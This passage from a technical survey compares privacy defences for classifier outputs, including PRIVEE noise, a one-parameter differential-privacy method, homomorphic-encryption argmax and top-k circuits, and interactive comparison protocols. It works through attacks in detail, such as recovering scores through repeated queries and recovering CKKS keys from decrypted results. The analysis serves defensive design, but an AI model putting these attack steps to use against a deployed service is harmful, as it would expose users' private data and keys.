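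They also prove that the released list never determines the original one. If a small amount of score moved from any class to another, slightly different draws would have produced the same release. For example, the lists (0.66, 0.24, 0.10) and (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) can both lead to the values in the table, the second one with draws of 0.74, 0.64 and 0.20. Infinitely many lists can lead to the same release, and the authors call this guarantee "ambiguity".

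This guarantee is weak because infinitely many lists would remain possible even if they all agreed to six decimal places. The protection depends on how far apart the possible lists can be, which depends on K. The intervals for u are 1/K wide, so with ten times as many classes, each draw can vary over only a tenth of the range.

PRIVEE's noise is also bounded, so an output that is possible for one list can be impossible for a similar one, which differential privacy does not allow. For example, the release in the table could not have come from a top score of 0.80. Madabushi and colleagues say they don't claim differential privacy because the noise is bounded and depends on rank. They describe PRIVEE-U as a pragmatic defence for settings that don't require a formal guarantee.

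As with OPE under a service-held key, all of this depends on the coordinator's honesty, because a coordinator that colluded with the recipient could release the original scores.

### How the error shrinks

If the recipient submits the same input again, the scores stay the same but the coordinator draws fresh noise. The smallest value released for a class therefore comes from the draw closest to the bottom of its interval. Madabushi and colleagues illustrate this with the scores 0.2 and 0.8 and σ = 1. Three queries return −0.72, −0.78 and −0.74 for the first class, whose interval starts at zero. The recipient adds 2/K = 1 to the smallest value, −0.78, and estimates the score as 0.22.

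After T queries, the expected error of this estimate is

c·σ / (K(1 + σL)(T + 1)),

where c is the true score and L is the lower end of the class's interval. For the top class, L is 1 − 1/K. The authors simulated up to 1,000 queries on one MNIST input and one CIFAR-10 input, and the average error closely followed the formula. Both datasets have 10 classes, but the formula holds for any K. For a top score of 0.5 and σ = 4.8 it gives:

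| Classes | Largest possible error, 1 query | Expected error, 1 query | Expected error, 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.023 | 0.0041 |
| 100 | 0.0042 | 0.0021 | 0.00038 |
| 1,000 | 0.00041 | 0.00021 | 0.000038 |

An attacker who knows the public settings therefore learns the top score more precisely as K grows, and with 100 classes one query gets them within half a percentage point. An attacker can do better than the table by assuming that the draw fell in the middle of its interval, which for a single query roughly halves the expected error, to about 0.011 at 10 classes.

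Increasing the noise does not solve this, because as σ grows, the 1 in the formula's denominator becomes negligible and σ cancels out. For one query and a top score of 0.5, the expected error cannot exceed 0.028 at 10 classes or 0.0025 at 100, whatever ρ is. The multipliers become very large, but the attacker knows almost exactly the ratio between the smallest and largest possible ones. The lowest-ranked class is an exception because its interval starts at zero, so its uncertainty keeps growing with σ. However, its score is at most 0.01 when there are 100 classes.

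Keeping σ secret would not help much either, because the scores must add up to one, which gives the attacker an equation for σ. In the three-class example, an attacker who assumes that every draw fell in the middle of its interval estimates σ at about 4.7, close to the true value of 4.8.

The narrowing also helps the feature inference attack, which turns gaps between log-scores into linear equations. With three classes and σ = 4.8, the release confines the gap between the top two log-scores to a range about 0.8 wide. With 100 classes, that range is about 0.017 wide, and there are 99 gaps instead of two. Extra classes therefore give the attacker more equations with less noise in each. Madabushi and colleagues did not test the equation-solving attack because it needs the original scores, but an attacker could run it on scores recovered this way and get approximate answers.

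### A query budget and separate scales

Madabushi and colleagues recommend detecting repeated inputs and limiting how often a recipient may submit each one. They derive the limit from the exact probability that the estimate above falls within a chosen tolerance. With the same top score of 0.5 and σ = 4.8, a service that wants at most a 50% chance of the attacker getting within 0.01 can allow two queries if there are 10 classes. With 100 classes, no limit works, because the first query already puts the attacker within 0.0042.

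The budget has other gaps. It limits the success of only one estimate, and the midpoint guess is better than that estimate when there are few queries. The active party also supplies some of the features, so it could change them slightly in each query to avoid submitting the same input twice. Since it knows the model, it could allow for the effect of these changes.

For models with many classes, the authors recommend PRIVEE-U+. They acknowledge that a shared σ protects less as the intervals narrow, and say that separate scales avoid this. In their tests on a 100-class dataset, PRIVEE-U+ resisted one of two attacks better than PRIVEE-U did and the other somewhat worse. The ceiling on the top score's error applies to any σ, including one chosen specially for the top class. If the attacker knows the scales, PRIVEE-U+ with 100 classes still leaves an expected error of at most 0.0025 on a top score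 of 0.5. Secret scales could protect more, since one sum cannot determine many unknowns, but the defence would then depend on a fixed secret, much like an encryption key. The authors leave the analysis of PRIVEE-U+ under repeated queries to future work.

Sending plain ranks avoids both problems. The ranks for a given input never change, so repeated queries reveal nothing more. A recipient can always work out the ranks from PRIVEE's output, so PRIVEE can't be safer than sending ranks. It could only be better for recipients who need approximate sizes as well as the order. Madabushi and colleagues mention two uses, combining several models and training a smaller model on the outputs, but the benefit they name for these uses is that the ranking is preserved.

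### The one-parameter defence

In *One Parameter Defense*, Ye, Shen and colleagues (2022) claim differential privacy for an older method that preserves the order of the scores. The method is meant to stop membership inference and model inversion by customers who can only submit inputs and read scores. Its single parameter is the privacy budget ε.

The method cuts the range from 0 to 1 at the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring scores. For the scores 0.2 and 0.8, the only cut is at 0.5. The method then takes five evenly spaced candidates from each piece, here 0 to 0.4 for the first score and 0.5 to 0.9 for the second. It replaces each score with one of its candidates at random, with closer candidates more likely to be chosen. This step applies the exponential mechanism, a standard tool of differential privacy. Because the pieces do not overlap, the scores keep their order.

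Suppose the method picks 0.4 and 0.9. It then multiplies both by ε/2 and applies softmax so the released scores add up to one. These scores are 0.38 and 0.62 with ε = 2, and 0.494 and 0.506 with ε = 0.1. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the top score cannot exceed 0.105, so every prediction looks like a near-tie.

Ye and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets, all with 10 classes. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, the accuracy of one membership inference attack fell from 70.4% to 49.8%, about the level of guessing, and the classifier's accuracy did not change. The results for model inversion were less clear. Reconstruction error on MNIST fell slightly, from 0.935 to 0.924, which by itself would favour the attacker. Ye and colleagues argue that this measure is a poor guide to whether a person can recognise an image, and that the reconstructions looked vaguer.

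The flattening in the second step protects only against someone who doesn't know about it. The difference between the logarithms of two released scores is ε/2 times the difference between the chosen candidates. An attacker who knows ε can therefore undo the softmax and recover the difference between the candidates, which is 0.5 in the example. Ye and colleagues assume that the modification is hidden from the attacker. They also tried training an attack on the modified scores, but the training did not converge. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025) cautions that MemGuard, an earlier defence that adds adversarial noise to the scores, may also work less well once an attacker adapts to its noise pattern.

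Ye and colleagues prove that the method satisfies (K·ε)-differential privacy, because each of the K random choices adds ε to the total. The guarantee weakens quickly as K grows. With ε = 0.1, replacing a list with a neighbouring one can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to 2.7 at 10 classes and 22,000 at 100.

The guarantee also covers very few pairs of lists. The proof counts two lists as neighbours only if they have the same cuts, meaning that each pair of adjacent scores, in sorted order, has the same sum in both lists. For example, (0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.50) and (0.07, 0.13, 0.32, 0.48) are neighbours. In general, every second score must rise by some amount and the others must fall by the same amount. If K is odd, this changes the total unless the amount is zero, so no two different score lists are neighbours and the guarantee covers no pairs at all.

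The random choice has a further problem. The preference for a candidate is one divided by its distance from the true score. In the paper's example, 0.2 is a candidate for the score 0.2, so that candidate's preference is infinite, but the exponential mechanism requires a finite limit on how much preferences can differ between neighbours.

Repeated queries use up the privacy budget here too. For ε = 0.01 and a total budget of 1, Ye and colleagues' formula allows 163 queries of the same input at 10 classes and one at 100. The formula is too permissive because it bounds the average loss, whereas differential privacy limits the worst case. Simply adding up the worst-case losses of 0.1 per query allows only ten queries at 10 classes.

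## Operation counts for finding the top class under homomorphic encryption

Order-preserving encryption and PRIVEE's noise need a coordinator who reads the true scores, but encrypted selection does not. An ordinary program finds the largest of K numbers with K − 1 comparisons, keeping the larger number each time. When a server works on ciphertexts, the comparison results stay encrypted, so it has to run the same sequence of operations for every input and combine the results arithmetically.

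### Turning a comparison into arithmetic

Under CKKS, the server can add ciphertexts, multiply them, and rotate the numbers packed inside one. To compare a with b, it computes a − b and approximates the sign function, which is 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero. It can't compute the sign function exactly because additions and multiplications produce only polynomials, which are continuous, and the sign function jumps at zero.

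Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Ranking, Order Statistics, and Sorting under CKKS*, use two polynomials from earlier work:

f(x) = (35x − 35x³ + 21x⁵ − 5x⁷) / 16

g(x) = (4589x − 16577x³ + 25614x⁵ − 12860x⁷) / 1024

For inputs near zero, g multiplies by about 4.5 and f by about 2.2. Once a value is close to 1 or −1, f moves it much closer still. For long lists, Mazzone and colleagues apply g three times and then f twice. Two differences, 0.01 and 0.001, then develop as follows:

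| Difference | g | g | g | f | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.199 | 0.773 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.090 | 0.195 | 0.411 |

The circuit's output shows that 0.01 is positive but is inconclusive for 0.001. Each polynomial has degree 7 and uses three levels, so the comparison has a multiplicative depth of about 15. A fourth application of g brings the result for 0.001 to 0.985 and uses three more levels. On average, each tenfold reduction in the difference requires one and a half more applications of g, or four to five levels. A single Chebyshev polynomial of high degree d needs only about log₂ d levels, but it requires about √d multiplications between ciphertexts and is usually slower.

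The differences also have to lie between −1 and 1, so the provider must fix a bound on the logits in advance. If logits can range from −20 to 20, the server divides every difference by 40, and a difference of 0.4 becomes 0.01.

The gaps between scores tend to shrink as K grows. If K scores were spread at random between 0 and 1, the top two would be 1/(K + 1) apart on average, which is 0.09 for 10 classes and 0.0001 for 10,000. The closest pair would be 1/(K² − 1) apart on average, or 0.01 for 10 classes and 0.00000001 for 10,000. To find the top class, the circuit only has to resolve the winner's lead, whereas a complete ranking requires it to resolve every gap. Random scores are a pessimistic model because trained classifiers often have a clear winner. But the circuit can't adapt to its input, so the designer has to choose a depth that also handles near ties.

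TFHE avoids the polynomial. Its basic ciphertext holds one small whole number, and operations on it add noise. Cong, Geelen and colleagues, in *Efficient and Secure k-NN Classification from Improved Data-Oblivious Programs and Homomorphic Encryption*, describe programmable bootstrapping as the only operation that reduces the noise. It also applies a lookup table to the encrypted number, so one table can produce the sign of the difference between two scores. Each comparison takes at least one bootstrapping. Scores that round to the same whole number still tie. Keeping K scores distinct takes at least log₂ K bits each, or 10 bits for 1,000 classes and 14 for 10,000.

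One CKKS method finds the top class without comparisons. It raises every score to a high power and divides by the sum of the powers, so the largest score dominates. With the eighth power, scores of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 give the first class 0.9997, but two scores of 0.34 and 0.33 give 0.56 and 0.44. Close scores therefore need much higher powers and very precise division. Masalha, Akavia and colleagues, in *Argmax and XGBoost Training over Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, found that this method gave wrong answers for 256 or more values spaced 2⁻¹⁵ apart, even with 15 rounds of the division algorithm. Their own comparison-based method handled 32,768 values at that spacing.

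### All pairs or a tournament

The server can compare every pair of classes at once and then find the class that won all its comparisons, or it can run a knockout tournament, in which the winners of one round are compared in the next.

| Classes | All pairs: comparisons | All pairs: rounds | Tournament: comparisons | Tournament: rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1 | 999 | 10 |
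| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 1 | 9,999 | 14 |

Under TFHE the tournament is the obvious choice, because the amount of computation grows with the total number of comparisons. Under CKKS the number of rounds matters more. A tournament over 10,000 classes has 14 rounds, which would take 210 levels if each comparison takes 15. Mazzone and colleagues' deepest circuit has at most 65 levels and already needed a ring dimension of 2¹⁷, which makes every operation slower. The tournament would therefore have to bootstrap several times.

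Each round must also pass on the winner without revealing it. If s is 1 when a beats b and 0 otherwise, the server computes s·a + (1 − s)·b, which takes another multiplication. If the comparison is undecided and gives s = 0.7, the score passed on is a blend of two nearly equal scores, which is harmless. But the label is blended in the same way, and a mix of 0.7 of class 3 and 0.3 of class 8 does not correspond to any class.

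### Filling the slots

A CKKS ciphertext with ring dimension 2¹⁶ has 32,768 slots, and evaluating the sign polynomial once on it compares 32,768 pairs. A CKKS circuit's cost therefore depends on the number of these packed comparisons. Masalha and colleagues give formulas for several methods, which lead to these counts with 32,768 slots:

| Method | 10 classes | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
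| All pairs | 1 | 31 | 3,052 | 305,176 |
| Tournament of pairs | 4 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Tournament of groups of four | 2 | 5 | 7 | not applicable |
| Masalha and colleagues' method | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

In the all-pairs method, the number of packed comparisons grows with K² once K² exceeds the 32,768 slots in a ciphertext, which happens at 182 classes. From there on, ten times as many classes take a hundred times as many packed comparisons. In a tournament, the scores fit into one ciphertext for up to 32,768 classes, and each further 32,768 classes add about one packed comparison.

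The last row grows so slowly because each round eliminates scores and frees slots, so the next round can use larger groups. With 32,768 scores, comparing pairs leaves 16,384 survivors. Groups of four have six pairs each, so the second round needs 24,576 comparisons, which fit into one ciphertext, and leaves 4,096 survivors. Groups of sixteen leave 256, whose 32,640 pairs also fit into one ciphertext. Four packed comparisons therefore replace fifteen rounds of a pairwise tournament. The measured gain over the best earlier method was smaller, at 1.6 times.

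### Phoenix: comparing every rotation

Jovanović, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *Private and Reliable Neural Network Inference*, built Phoenix to run encrypted predictions that come with guarantees of robustness or fairness. The server classifies many noisy copies of each input and counts how often each class wins, so it needs an argmax under encryption. Jovanović and colleagues name a lower risk of model stealing as an additional benefit, since the server no longer returns logits. Phoenix's argmax compares the list of scores with shifted copies of itself. Take the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 from the opening example and halve them so that every difference lies between −1 and 1:

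| Step | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled logits | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Rotated left by one | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Sign of the difference | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Rotated left by two | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Sign of the difference | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum of the signs | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Divided by 2K − 2, minus (K − 2)/(2K − 2) | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Sign again | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Halved, plus one half | 1 | 0 | 0 |

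The top class outscores every other class, so its sum is K − 1, and the rescaling step leaves that sum as the only positive number. The server performs K − 1 rotations and K sign evaluations. Because it compares the list of scores with every rotation of that list, it compares each pair of classes twice, once in each order.

The scores are held in one ciphertext and the answer in another. The algorithm needs a second copy of the scores next to the first for rotations to wrap around correctly, so K can be at most half the number of slots, or 16,384 in a ciphertext with 32,768 slots.

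Phoenix's rotated comparisons don't depend on one another, so they can all run in parallel, and the depth comes from two sign evaluations plus one level to clear unused slots. Each sign evaluation applies polynomials from Phoenix's own pair five times, with four levels per application, for a total of 4 × 10 + 1 = 41 levels. Jovanović and colleagues' depth formula does not contain K, although Mazzone and colleagues list Phoenix as needing K comparisons in sequence.

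K still affects the depth indirectly. After the rescaling, the winner's value is 1/(2K − 2), which is 0.056 for 10 classes and 0.00005 for 10,000. The last sign evaluation must distinguish this value from zero, however large the winner's lead was. With the polynomial g above, going from 10 to 10,000 classes would take about five more applications, or 15 levels, in this step alone. The errors in the signs also add up over K − 1 terms. To keep the total error below 1, each sign must be accurate to about 4 bits for 10 classes and 14 bits for 10,000.

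Jovanović and colleagues bound the error only when every pair of logits differs by more than a chosen threshold. But a near-tie between two losing classes is harmless in practice, because both lose to the winner, so neither class's comparison results can sum to more than K − 3.

Packing several predictions into one ciphertext reduces the number of sign evaluations per prediction when K is small. A prediction occupies 2K slots, so 1,638 ten-class predictions fit into 32,768 slots and share 10 sign evaluations. With 1,000 classes, 16 predictions share 1,000 evaluations, and with 10,000 classes a single prediction needs all 10,000. The number of evaluations per prediction therefore grows roughly as K². Phoenix instead fills the slots with noisy copies of a single input. A service that classifies each input only once can share evaluations only if one key holder submits many inputs together, because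 predictions under different keys can't occupy the same ciphertext.

*SecPE* (2025), a design that combines a language model's answers to several prompts, handles 1,024 entries. It computes sign(yᵢ − y_max) + 1 for every score yᵢ, where y_max is the maximum, which gives 1 for the top class and 0 for the others. This takes a single packed comparison for the whole list, but the server has to find the encrypted maximum first. The formula also relies on the winner's difference being zero, where the polynomial is steepest. Five applications of g magnify a small error about 1,800 times, so an error of 0.0001 in the maximum would become about 0.2.

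### A tournament inside one ciphertext

Zhang, Duan and Lu, in *An Efficient Homomorphic Argmax Approximation for Privacy-Preserving Neural Networks* (2024), cut the number of sign evaluations by running a tournament within the packed list. Their algorithm needs K to be a power of two, so a ten-class classifier would need padding to 16. Each round has three parts:

1. The server adds up rotated copies of the list so that the first slot of each group holds that group's surviving score. This works because the scores of eliminated classes are already zero.
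2. It subtracts each group's survivor from its neighbour's and evaluates the sign polynomial once for all groups.
3. It spreads the outcome across both groups, adds it to a running tally for each class, and multiplies the losing scores by zero.

In the paper's example, the eight scores are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.5. The first round leaves 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, the second leaves 0.6 and 0.8, and the third leaves 0.8. Only the fifth class wins every round. A final sign evaluation turns its tally into 1 and the other tallies into 0.

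With K = 2ᵏ classes, the tournament method takes k + 1 sign evaluations and k(k + 1) rotations, while Phoenix takes 2ᵏ of each. For 1,024 classes, that is 11 sign evaluations and 110 rotations, compared with 1,024 of each in Phoenix. The tournament needs more rotations than Phoenix when K is small, and the two counts are about equal at 32 classes, where the tournament needs 30 and Phoenix needs 32.

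The tournament needs more depth because its sign evaluations have to run one after another. At 15 levels each, they take 75 levels for 16 classes, 165 for 1,024 and 225 for 16,384, before counting the multiplications that zero out the losing entries. For 1,024 classes, Phoenix does a thousand evaluations at little depth, while the tournament does eleven at great depth. Which method takes less computation depends on how much computation bootstrapping requires. NEXUS, a system for running language models under CKKS, also uses a sequence of about log₂ K comparisons.

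### Ranking with a single comparison

Mazzone and colleagues keep the depth low and also use far more of each ciphertext than Phoenix does. They copy the scores into a square grid twice, once with the list repeated along every row and once along every column. Subtracting one grid from the other and evaluating one comparison compares all pairs. For the same three logits, each entry in the result tells whether the column's class beats the row's class, with 0.5 for a tie:

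| | Class 1 (2.0) | Class 2 (1.0) | Class 3 (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against class 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Against class 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Against class 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Column total plus 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Each column total is a class's rank, and the highest score has rank K. To find the top class, the server applies an indicator function that is 1 between K − 0.5 and K + 0.5 and 0 elsewhere. The method therefore uses two comparisons in sequence, whatever K is. Filling the grids takes about 4 log₂ K rotations, because each rotation doubles the number of copies. If two classes tie for first, a variant of the comparison gives both the top rank, and the answer marks both.

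The grid needs K² slots. A ciphertext with 32,768 slots has room for 181 classes, but the method works with powers of two, so the practical limit is 128. Longer lists must be split into L blocks of 128, and the server compares every block with itself and every other block. Comparing block 1 with block 2 also gives the result for block 2 against block 1, so L(L + 1)/2 packed comparisons are enough. For 1,024 classes, L is 8 and the server needs 36 comparisons. For 2,048 classes it needs 136, more than the test machine's 64 threads could run at once.

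Memory use also grows, from 2.95 GB for 128 elements to 165 GB for 16,384 in a search for the minimum run on all threads. A search for the maximum needs the same resources.

Rovida, Leporati and Basile (2026), in *Lightweight sorting in approximate homomorphic encryption*, follow the same plan for sorting and reduce the depth from at most 65 levels to 29 at the same precision. Much of the saving comes from replacing step-shaped functions with smooth ones. To test whether a rank equals a given number, they use sin(πx)/(πx), where x is the difference between the two. This function is 1 at zero and 0 at every other whole number. Because ranks are whole numbers or very close to them, it gives the right values without any jump. The polynomial approximating it across K ranks needs a degree of at least roughly πK, so the depth of this test still grows with log K.

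Their circuit also separates values 0.001 apart, whereas Mazzone and colleagues worked with 0.01. The range from 0 to 1 fits at most 101 values spaced at least 0.01 apart, or 1,001 spaced at least 0.001 apart. A complete ranking of 10,000 scores in that range would therefore contain many classes that the circuit can't separate.

For systems with few slots, Rovida and colleagues describe a sorting network that needs a number of slots proportional to K instead of K². It computes the smaller of two numbers as a − max(0, a − b). Since max(0, x) has no jump, a shallow polynomial approximates it well, with more than 10 bits of precision at depth 9. The network outputs sorted scores, but a classifier that withholds its scores must return labels. Moving each label along with its score requires a yes-or-no result from every comparison, which again requires the sign function.

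### Networks for the top k

Some services need to return several candidates, such as the three most likely diagnoses. In *Revisiting Oblivious Top-k Selection with Applications to Secure k-NN Classification*, Cong, Geelen and colleagues look for the fewest comparisons that select the top k of K encrypted values. Quicksort is unsuitable because it chooses each comparison based on earlier outcomes, which stay encrypted. Networks that fix every comparison in advance work on ciphertexts without change. They are built from comparators, each of which takes two values and outputs the smaller on one wire and the larger on the other.

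The simplest way to find the top k of K classes is to find the maximum k times, which takes on the order of kK comparators. Sorting the list with Batcher's odd-even merge network takes on the order of K log² K, and many of those comparisons are unnecessary for finding the top k. Cong and colleagues remove them by dividing the list into small groups, sorting each, and repeatedly merging pairs of sorted groups while keeping only the best k from each merge. This takes on the order of K log² k comparators. For small k, a construction published by Yao in 1980 uses fewer, roughly K log₂(k + 1), so Cong and colleagues combine the two methods, choosing whichever takes fewer comparators at each stage.

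Their example selects 3 values out of 16 with 35 comparators, at most 9 of them in sequence. Batcher's full sort would take 63. Merging two sorted triples takes five comparators, so the same pattern needs 2,555 comparators for 1,024 classes and 40,955 for 16,384. If the recipient doesn't need the three classes in order, the last merger can skip some comparators, which also withholds their order.

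Cong and colleagues implement their network in TFHE, where depth is not an obstacle and running time depends on the total number of comparisons. An earlier TFHE method compared every pair of values, which takes 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 values, while a top-3 network takes about 2,500. The earlier method also returned one encrypted 0 or 1 per value, so its output grew with K, while a network can return only k encrypted labels.

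The designs side by side, for class counts that are powers of two and CKKS ciphertexts with 32,768 slots:

| Design | Comparisons for 16 / 1,024 / 16,384 classes | Longest sequence of comparisons | Ciphertexts holding the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix (CKKS) | 16 / 1,024 / 16,384 packed | 2 / 2 / 2 | 1 |
| Tree-structured argmax (CKKS) | 5 / 11 / 15 packed | 5 / 11 / 15 | 1 |
| Ranking (CKKS) | 1 / 36 / 8,256 packed, plus one indicator per block | 2 / 2 / 2 | 1 / 8 / 128 blocks |
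| Top-3 network (TFHE) | 35 / 2,555 / 40,955 single | 9 / 27 / 39 | K |

A packed comparison in CKKS and a single comparison in TFHE are different operations, so the rows can't be used to compare running times, but they do show how the work grows with the number of classes. When the number of classes grows 16-fold, from 1,024 to 16,384, the work also grows 16-fold for Phoenix and the top-3 network. It grows about 230-fold for ranking, and by about a third for the tree-structured argmax, in exchange for a deeper circuit.

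### When a decrypted result exposes the key

CKKS decrypts to a slightly wrong number, and the error can reveal the secret key. Li and Micciancio (2020) showed this with an attack that only requires seeing decrypted results. They recovered complete keys in modest running times from the major open-source libraries of the day, including HEAAN, SEAL, HElib and PALISADE.

A toy example with whole numbers modulo 97 and the secret key 7 shows how a decrypted CKKS result can reveal the key. To encrypt 40, the sender picks 23 at random, adds an error of 2, and computes 40 + 2 − 23 × 7 = −119, which is 75 modulo 97. The ciphertext is the pair (75, 23). Decryption computes 75 + 23 × 7 = 236, which is 42 modulo 97, and CKKS would release 42 as a good approximation of 40. Anyone who has the ciphertext and the number 42 can solve 75 + 23s = 42 modulo 97 and get s = 7. An exact scheme would release 40,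 and the same calculation would give 28 instead of 7. Real CKKS keys have tens of thousands of coefficients, but a single decrypted ciphertext supplies one equation for each coefficient.

The attacker needs both the ciphertext and its decryption, so a customer who holds the key and keeps the result private is safe. If the customer shares the exact decrypted numbers with the provider, which still has the ciphertext, the provider can compute the key and read every input the customer encrypted with it. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* describes a similar risk when several data owners encrypt under a common key. An owner who receives the decrypted model may be able to recover the key and read the other owners' data.

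Adding random noise after decryption hides the error. In *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption using Differential Privacy*, Li, Micciancio and colleagues calculate how much noise a security proof requires. For a security level of κ bits and q released decryptions, the result loses about κ/2 + log₂√q + 3 bits of precision. With κ = 128 and a million decryptions, that is 64 + 10 + 3 = 77 bits. Mazzone and colleagues scale the numbers in their ciphertexts by a factor of 30 to 59 bits, so this noise would overwhelm them. The designer therefore has to reserve a larger scale for the final result.

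Li and colleagues also propose a relaxed security definition that requires fewer bits of security against statistical attacks than against computational ones. With 64 bits of statistical security and 128 bits of computational security, the loss in a typical setting falls from about 75 bits to about 45, roughly the size of one CKKS level. They prove that with Gaussian noise, a loss of at least κ/4 bits, minus a logarithmic term, is unavoidable.

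Encrypted selection can be protected with less computation because its output consists of zeros and ones. Rounding 0.9998 to 1 and 0.0003 to 0 before anyone else sees them removes the error, and Li and Micciancio also proposed rounding as a countermeasure. It works only if the error practically never changes the rounded value, since a wrong result would again depend on the key. Rounding also helps hide the scores. Without it, an undecided comparison can leave a value such as 0.41 in the output, from which the recipient could infer that the top two scores were nearly equal. When customers decrypt for themselves, the server can't enforce rounding and has to evaluate further polynomials to bring the output closer to 0 and 1, which uses more levels.

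A service that adds noise must scale it to the worst error the circuit could produce, because Li and colleagues showed that scaling it to the measured error in each ciphertext leaves the scheme open to attack. Each additional level that a larger K requires raises this worst-case error.

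## Communication counts for finding the top class by interactive protocol

A server that selects the top class under homomorphic encryption does all the computation and exchanges only two messages with the customer. The long computation has limited this approach. According to *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025), published implementations handle only small inputs or decrypt the logits before taking the argmax. Interactive protocols need much less computation but more messages, whose number and size depend on the number of classes, K.

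### Returning every score encrypted

The simplest protocol is the user-held key arrangement, in which the server sends back all K scores encrypted and the customer reads them.

A real CKKS ciphertext is a pair of lists, rather than the pair of numbers in the previous section's toy example. Each list has N numbers modulo q, so the ciphertext takes about 2 · N · log₂ q bits. With N = 65,536 and a 60-bit modulus, that is 983,040 bytes, or 0.98 MB, while ten unencrypted 4-byte scores take 40 bytes.

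The ciphertext has 32,768 slots and is the same size whether they are full or empty. The size of the reply therefore rises in steps:

| Classes | Unencrypted scores | Ciphertexts | Encrypted reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 bytes | 1 | 0.98 MB |
| 1,000 | 4 kB | 1 | 0.98 MB |
| 32,768 | 131 kB | 1 | 0.98 MB |
| 32,769 | 131 kB | 2 | 1.97 MB |
| 100,000 | 400 kB | 4 | 3.93 MB |

An encrypted argmax doesn't automatically shrink the reply, because it outputs a 0 or 1 for each class, and these fill the same slots as the scores. The server can multiply each entry by its class number and add the results into a single number, but that number still occupies a whole ciphertext.

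The table assumes that the server packs the scores tightly. Other layouts spread data across more ciphertexts. *Volley Revolver* (Chiang, 2025), for example, encrypts a large image as one ciphertext per column of pixels. If the server used a separate ciphertext for each class, so that each slot could hold a different input's score, it would send 9.8 MB for 10 classes and 983 MB for 1,000. That is reasonable for a batch of 32,768 inputs but very wasteful for a single input.

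*SecONNds* (Balla, 2025) describes one of several ways to compress the reply. Cheetah, an earlier system for secure inference, writes values directly into the coefficients of the ciphertext and extracts only the relevant ones. To decrypt one coefficient, the customer needs one number from the first list and the whole second list. A ten-class reply could therefore leave out nearly all of the first list but would still take 0.49 MB.

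A smaller modulus also reduces traffic. Balla attributes the low traffic of another system, HELiKs, to careful control of the noise in its ciphertexts, which keeps them small. HELiKs sent 124 MiB for the convolutions of one image model, compared with 205 MiB for Cheetah. If the customer will show the decrypted numbers to others, the noise that protects the key takes up about 45 more bits, and the ciphertext grows to 1.7 MB.

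When there are few classes, moving the finished result into a smaller ring reduces communication the most, since a 60-bit modulus doesn't need N = 65,536 to be secure. With N = 4,096, a ciphertext takes 61 kB and holds 2,048 scores. A full ciphertext takes 30 bytes per score at any ring size, so at 100,000 classes the smaller ring reduces communication by less than a quarter.

### One secure comparison

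To keep the scores from the customer as well, the two sides can split them into secret shares. The server adds a random number to each encrypted score before sending it. The customer decrypts the masked scores and the server keeps the masks, so neither can read a score. The server still has to send the encrypted reply, and the comparisons add more traffic.

Suppose the two sides want to know whether 66 is larger than 24, and they hold shares of both numbers modulo 256. The customer's shares are 250 and 50, and the server's are 72 and 230. Each side subtracts its second share from its first modulo 256, which leaves the customer with 200 and the server with 98. These add up to 42 modulo 256.

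A negative difference would appear as a number from 128 to 255, so the parties only need to find out whether the sum is in that range. Each party splits its number into a top bit and a remainder, which are 1 and 72 for the customer and 0 and 98 for the server. The top bit of the sum depends on these two bits and on whether the remainders add up to 128 or more. They do if 127 − 72 = 55 is smaller than 98. The customer knows 55 and the server knows 98, so they must compare two private numbers. Andrew Yao introduced this as the millionaires' problem, in which two rich people want to know who is richer without stating their wealth.

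The standard solution, which Balla traces to the CrypTFlow2 system, cuts the numbers into pieces of four bits. Here 55 becomes (3, 7) and 98 becomes (6, 2). The comparison then takes three steps:

1. For each piece, the server prepares a table with an entry for each of the 16 values the customer might hold. For its piece 6, the entry for i records whether i is smaller than 6 and whether it equals 6. The server flips the answers with random bits that it keeps.
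2. The customer fetches entry 3 by oblivious transfer, a protocol that gives the customer the chosen entry and nothing else, and doesn't tell the server which entry it was. Customer and server now hold shares of each answer.
3. They combine the pieces. The first number is smaller if its high piece is smaller, or if the high pieces are equal and its low piece is smaller. Here 3 < 6 settles it.

Step 3 multiplies secret bits, which requires the parties to exchange messages. For each multiplication, they prepare a triple made up of shared random bits a and b and their shared product c = ab. To multiply x by y, they reveal only e = x ⊕ a and f = y ⊕ b, where ⊕ adds bits and drops the carry. Each party can then compute its share of xy = c ⊕ eb ⊕ fa ⊕ ef on its own. Each multiplication takes four bits of traffic and uses up one triple. Mann and colleagues warn that reusing a triple leaks data.

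Finally, the parties use two more oblivious transfers to compute shares of the larger number as 24 + s × 42, where s is the shared result of the comparison.

A 32-bit score is split into eight pieces. Li, Totonchi Asl and colleagues (2026), in *TAMI-MPC*, count two rounds for the table look-ups, log₂ 8 = 3 for combining the pieces and two for selecting the larger number, a total of seven. They count a request and its reply as two rounds, so each round takes at least half the network's round-trip time.

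### From one comparison to K classes

If the parties compare the scores one after another, the K − 1 comparisons take 7(K − 1) rounds. A tournament also uses K − 1 comparisons, but the parties run all the comparisons at each level in parallel, so it takes only 7⌈log₂ K⌉ rounds.

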